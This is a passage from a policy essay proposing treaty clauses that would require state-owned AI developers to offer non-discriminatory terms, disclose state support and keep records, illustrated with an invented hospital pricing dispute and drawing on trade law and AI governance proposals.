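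Some risks depend on the customer's country. A government might have the legal power to demand passwords from any hospital on its territory, which would worry the developer of a model that can write cyberattacks. Refusing to sell for that reason would exclude every customer in the country, just as discrimination by nationality would. The developer should have to apply the same reasoning to every country with a similar law, including its own government's allies. It should also have to consider a milder safeguard, such as switching off the model's hacking abilities, which a hospital does not need.

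A cautious developer might respond by putting every customer through its most expensive check. A $60,000 check adds $3 per million tokens for a customer that uses 20 billion tokens, but only 30 cents for one that uses 200 billion. Treating all customers the same in this way would cost small ones the most per token, so the clause has to allow lighter checks for less risky uses.

### Clause 3: chip purchases

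> A developer must choose chips on price, quality, availability and other commercial grounds. No government may instruct it, directly or indirectly, to prefer or avoid chips from a particular country.

The first sentence adapts GATT's Article XVII, and the second adapts China's 2001 promise about its state companies. The OECD's 2024 guidelines for state-owned enterprises also recommend that state companies buy through open, competitive processes with objective selection criteria.

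A laboratory under instructions to buy domestic chips can justify almost any such purchase on grounds of "availability" by choosing a high enough estimate of the risk that foreign support will be cut off. Suppose foreign chips cost $100 million, equivalent domestic ones cost $130 million, and losing support for the foreign chips would cost the laboratory $200 million. The domestic chips cost $30 million more, so they are the better deal if the laboratory puts the chance of a cutoff at 20 percent (an expected loss of $40 million), but not if it puts the chance at 10 percent (an expected loss of $20 million).

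Ignoring the risk would be worse, since it is real and private buyers account for it. The clause could instead require the laboratory to record its estimate of the risk before it sees the bids. A reviewer could then compare that estimate with those of private buyers and with the figure the laboratory gives its own lenders. This would expose a careless excuse, but a laboratory that prepared its excuse well could probably still avoid detection.

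China could also object that it should not have to stay open to chips that Washington may withdraw next month. The clause could therefore be limited to chips whose exporting government has promised to keep licences in place for, say, three years. Each side would get something, as in the 2008 principles on sovereign funds. Neither government is likely to agree to this for the most advanced chips, so the clause would matter mainly for older chips and for trade among other countries.

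### Clause 4: state finance behind exports

> A developer that exports must disclose the state support behind its sales, including grants, loans, guarantees, share purchases and cheap supplies, whether it comes from a government or another state company.

The trans-Pacific agreement is the model for such a rule, both for its questions about support programmes and for what Ma calls its dual-role doctrine. The OECD guidelines list cheap supplies to ask about, including energy, water, land and access to data.

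Governments would have to choose between requiring disclosure of state support and banning that support. A ban would do more for competitors, but it would be a structural rule because it would restrict how a government finances its own company. Disclosure would not stop a subsidised laboratory from taking a rival's customers, but it would give other governments the evidence they need to use their own subsidy laws. The EU already has a subsidy law that covers services.

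Disclosure for each sale would miss general funding. If a government puts $500 million into a developer without linking it to any customer, the money will not appear in any export contract. The developer would therefore also have to publish a yearly statement of all the support it received.

A state-owned developer would need to keep separate accounts for domestic public services. The OECD guidelines recommend that governments fund the net cost of such services separately and disclose it, so that the money does not subsidise other business. A laboratory that received $20 million to tutor local schoolchildren would have to show that it had not used any of the money to subsidise cheap sales abroad.

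An exception for public services should cover only services to the public at home, as it does in the trans-Pacific agreement. The exception in the EU–Mercosur chapter is too broad. It excuses a state company from acting commercially when it fulfils its "public mandate or purpose", and a footnote can be read to include any task the government assigns. Under that reading, a government could exempt its AI laboratory by assigning it the task of winning foreign customers.

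### Clause 5: a duty on the government

> A government may not order or pressure a developer to treat customers differently based on nationality, or reward it for doing so, except under clause 7. It must put any such order in writing.

Under Article XVII, governments already may not prevent companies from trading on non-discriminatory terms, and the 1988 ruling on Japanese chips supports extending that ban to informal pressure. This clause would excuse a developer that has a written order, and the customer's government would bring its claim against the government that gave the order. Without the clause, a developer could defend any discrimination by saying that a sensible business obeys its government.

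Officials can still give orders by telephone, but the clause gives developers a reason to ask for them in writing, because a developer that discriminates without a written order has to pay for it. A private company with many foreign customers would probably ask. The director of a state laboratory, whose job depends on the ministry, might prefer to pay. The clause would work least well for the developers closest to the state, and complainants against them would have to rely more on records.

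### Clause 6: records and reporting

> A developer must keep its contracts, prices, refusals, safety-check results and notes of official contacts for five years, and report its standard terms every year. It must answer a reviewer's questions within 30 days. If it withholds records, the reviewer may assume they would have hurt its case.

The deadline and the adverse assumption come from the trans-Pacific agreement's dispute procedure. Other texts are much less strict. The EU–Mercosur chapter requires a government to answer written questions about a state company only "to the extent possible". Article XVII, in the text published by the WTO, has a confidentiality exemption that could cover most price lists.

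Developers will object that these files are sensitive. A record of failed security checks shows which hospitals are easy to hack, and a foreign inspector might pass it on. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar problem, that inspectors might learn how to build advanced models. It proposes leaving most monitoring of companies to national regulators, so that fewer secrets cross borders.

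That solution is weaker when the government that appoints the regulator also owns the laboratory. Trager and colleagues themselves quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who said that an elevator inspection by the owner of the house would be less credible. As a compromise, national regulators could handle ordinary complaints, and foreign reviewers could join them when the accused developer is state-owned. The foreign reviewers could read sensitive files on site. The IAEA similarly protects intelligence that governments share with it by limiting access to a few staff who sign confidentiality agreements.

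### Clause 7: security

> A government may set aside these duties to protect essential security. It must state the threat, the customers affected and why a milder measure would not work. The measure ends after 90 days unless the government renews it with fresh reasons.

WTO panels already require a government to describe its security interest and act in good faith. The question about milder measures comes from the stricter "necessity test", which WTO judges apply to trade restrictions meant to protect things such as human health. Trager and colleagues list the test's four factors: how important the interest is, how much the measure helps, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

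The United States and China would almost certainly refuse to let foreign reviewers weigh all four. Reviewers could instead check only that the government gave reasons, that the measure plausibly fits those reasons and that the government considered the obvious alternatives. They could not replace its judgement of the threat. In an emergency, the government could act at once and explain within two weeks. It could keep its intelligence secret if it showed a security-cleared reviewer enough to test the explanation.

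A determined government could still write a plausible paragraph every 90 days, but each one would have to fit the particular restriction. It could not, for example, use a paragraph about cyberattacks to explain why a hospital should pay triple for a model that reads chest scans.

### A price of $2 and a price of $6

All the figures in this example are invented. A state laboratory sells the same model over the internet to one hospital group in country A and another in country B, and each group uses 50 billion tokens a year. The group in country A pays $2 per million tokens, or $100,000 a year, and the group in country B pays $6, or $300,000 a year. The laboratory says that $1 of the $4 difference per million tokens reflects the higher cost of serving country B.

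| Question | Who must prove it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Are the two sales comparable? | Country B | Contracts, model versions, volumes and dates |
| Does $1 reflect cost? | The laboratory | Invoices for support and safety checks |
| Is there a commercial reason for the other $3? | The laboratory | Rivals' prices and the prices it charges in similar countries |
| Did the government order the difference? | Country B | Written orders, notes of calls and the timing of price changes |

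Country B has its own contract but not country A's, so it would start from the published offer and ask the reviewer to obtain the other contract. It could then compare the prices using the method in the trans-Pacific rules on price undercutting, in the text from Global Affairs Canada, which is to compare prices at the same level of trade and at similar times, and adjust for other differences. Country B could not, for example, compare what its hospitals pay with what a bulk reseller pays in country A.

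The laboratory then produces its invoices. Support in country B's language costs an extra $20,000 a year, and the safety check cost an extra $30,000. The total is $50,000, or $1 per million tokens, as the laboratory said. But the laboratory carried out the check only once, for a three-year contract. Spread over three years, the check costs $10,000 a year, which brings the total extra cost to $30,000 a year, or 60 cents per million tokens. The laboratory still has to explain the remaining $3.40 per million tokens.

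The laboratory's best argument is that demand differs between the two countries. Perhaps a rival sells a similar model for $2.20 in country A, while country B's hospitals have no good alternative. A private seller would also charge more where customers have less choice, and Article XVII allows for that. The reviewer could test this against country C, which has no rival supplier either. If hospitals there pay $5.50, the laboratory's pricing looks consistent, but if they pay $2.50, the lack of a rival does not explain country B's price.

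If the rule banned all pricing by demand, the laboratory might charge everyone $4, and country A's hospitals would pay twice as much as before. Allowing pricing by demand seems better, as long as the laboratory treats similar markets similarly. However, the laboratory could then lawfully charge a country with no alternatives far more than its neighbour.

If country C pays $2.50, country B should win against the laboratory without proving any government order. A claim against the government needs more evidence. Suppose the price in country B doubled a week after the country opposed the laboratory's government in a United Nations vote. The timing is suspicious but could be a coincidence. If an employee remembers a call from the ministry that week and the laboratory has no note of it, the reviewer could reasonably draw a conclusion from the missing record.

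Winning might not make the model cheaper. With a justified difference of 60 cents, the laboratory could satisfy the duty of equal treatment either by cutting country B's price to $2.60 or by raising country A's to $5.40. A refund of $3.40 per million tokens, or $170,000 for each year they overpaid, would help country B's hospitals more reliably.

The laboratory could also release the model's weights for free and close its online service. Both countries would then get the same terms and a price of zero, but country A's hospitals could use a cheap local data centre, while country B's would have to spend $400,000 a year on servers and engineers. The release may even fall outside the rule, because the EU–Mercosur definition of commercial activity, like the trans-Pacific one, excludes work done without a profit motive. Free weights are not always a way to evade the rule, though, and country B's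 hospitals would be better off than before if an independent company there offered the same model online for $2.50.

Aid can also hide a discount from the comparison. The laboratory could raise country A's price to $6 while its government gave country A's health ministry $200,000 a year for "digital health". The two prices would match, but country A's net cost would still be $100,000. A reviewer should ask whether country A would lose the money if it chose another model. If it would, the aid is a discount. If the aid has no such condition, the reviewer has nothing to compare, even if both governments understand what the money is for.

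Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three ways to spread the gains from AI to other countries, which are sharing resources such as computing power, access to models, and money. A government could combine all three in a package that has no market price. They warn that powerful states could use such offers to pressure weaker ones, but they also expect that market forces alone may bring the benefits to poorer countries late. A ban on generous packages would therefore hurt some of the countries the rule is meant to help. Extending clause 4 to require governments to declare the aid and its value would be better.

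### Clause 8: enforcement

> A customer may complain to a reviewer, who must decide within 60 days and may order the developer to correct its terms and refund an overcharge. If the developer or its government ignores the order, other governments may restrict the developer's access to their markets in proportion to the harm.

The first sentence describes a court-like remedy, in which a reviewer hears both sides, decides what happened in one case and orders a correction that fits the loss. The trans-Pacific rule on local courts provides a similar remedy for ordinary civil claims. But a court order may have little effect if the laboratory has no staff, property or bank account in the customer's country.

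Governments can put pressure on a developer by withholding access to a market it wants. This can work even when the developer has no local assets, and a government can sometimes act before a long case ends. However, the pressure depends on the size of the market, not the strength of the complaint, and it does not return $170,000 to anyone. Governments have three main ways to use market access.

**Chip licences.** American approvals for Gulf companies already come with security and reporting conditions, and a licence could also require a reference offer and equal terms. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that chips provide so much leverage because few companies can make them. Only one to three companies can do many of the steps in making advanced chips, while each controlled good used in nuclear technology has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.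 He proposes that countries without a certified system for regulating advanced AI should not be able to import the best chips.

Chip licences suit Belfield's aim of safe development better than they suit fair dealing. The United States would decide whether a foreign laboratory treated its customers properly while American companies competed for those customers. It might also care little about hospital prices in country B. Losing a licence would not threaten China Telecom, which trained its recent model on Huawei chips. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms let developers build leading models with less computing power.

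**Public procurement.** Any government can refuse to buy from a developer that has no reference offer or keeps no records. Trade rules on state companies mostly exempt government purchases, so such a refusal is legally easier than an import ban, although some governments have signed separate procurement agreements that limit it. A small country has little leverage. If ten health ministries that each spend $300,000 a year bought together, they could offer a $3 million contract, which might persuade a developer to publish its terms but would hardly change its government's foreign policy.

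Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and certify countries instead of companies. To qualify, a country would need suitable laws and regulators able to enforce them. Participating governments would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips to those countries.

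Trager and colleagues would also make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Normally, a government that punishes a rule-breaker bears the burden while others benefit, so each waits for another to act. Under this proposal, a government that failed to apply the restrictions would risk losing its own certificate. They acknowledge that if one or two of the largest markets left the scheme, others might follow.

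They point to similar systems for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The share of countries complying with international recommendations on money laundering rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. This is good evidence that the threat of exclusion gets governments to pass laws, but weaker evidence that the laws work, because nobody can measure money laundering well.

The same system could certify that a country had adopted the clauses on equal terms, records and government orders. This makes some sense for state-owned laboratories, because the government that owns the laboratory would lose the certificate. But certification judges a country's whole system. Country B's hospitals could be right about their $6 price and get nothing, because the laboratory's country could still deserve its certificate.

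The opposite mistake, withdrawing the certificate of the laboratory's country over one contract, would do more damage. A carmaker there could lose its export markets over a $170,000 overcharge because its engineers had used a local model. Import bans should therefore be reserved for general failures, such as a government that has no reviewer or never answers questions. They would also be hard to apply, because a customs officer cannot tell which model engineers used to design a car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products.

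They argue that their import bans would probably be lawful under WTO rules, mainly because the bans would protect people from dangerous AI. That argument is much weaker for bans that enforce fair pricing, since higher prices do not usually endanger lives. Governments that joined the treaty could agree to accept such bans from one another. But a ban that enforced only equal pricing would probably breach the most-favoured-nation rule if it were applied to a WTO member outside the treaty.

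### What the rule cannot reach

A laboratory could train a model that helps people design biological weapons, store it carelessly and never sell access to it. The laboratory would still comply with all eight clauses, because they deal with buying and selling. If it did sell access, offering equal terms could give every customer the same access to an unsafe model.

Preventing that requires rules about development itself. Trager and colleagues suggest that countries license training runs above a certain amount of computing, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Belfield suggests risk assessments before the largest training runs. These duties would apply to a laboratory's internal work, so accepting a conduct rule would not commit a government to them. Chip licences could support both kinds of rule, but a laboratory that followed every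 pricing rule might still have poor security.

Some state support would also stay hidden. Clause 4 can reveal a written loan or guarantee, but not a bank's unwritten belief that the government will rescue the laboratory. Cheap electricity is hard to value where a state company is the only supplier, and a government that wants to conceal a payment can send it through a supplier that undercharges the laboratory. Investigators with the power to inspect company accounts would find more of this support, but mostly for companies that do business in their territory.

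Almost every model for the rule excludes military use. The trans-Pacific agreement lets a state company supply its own government exclusively for governmental functions, and Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI. General AI laws often have the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence and national security out of its survey, partly because governments often regulate them through unpublished documents. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a country with no published military rule has a secret one.

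A laboratory may sell the same model to hospitals and to its country's army, and the clauses would cover only the sales to hospitals. The EU–Mercosur chapter goes further and excludes state-owned companies in the defence sector. If an AI rule copied that wording, a government could avoid the rule by moving its laboratory under the defence ministry. Excluding military sales rather than whole companies would keep the laboratory's civilian customers protected.
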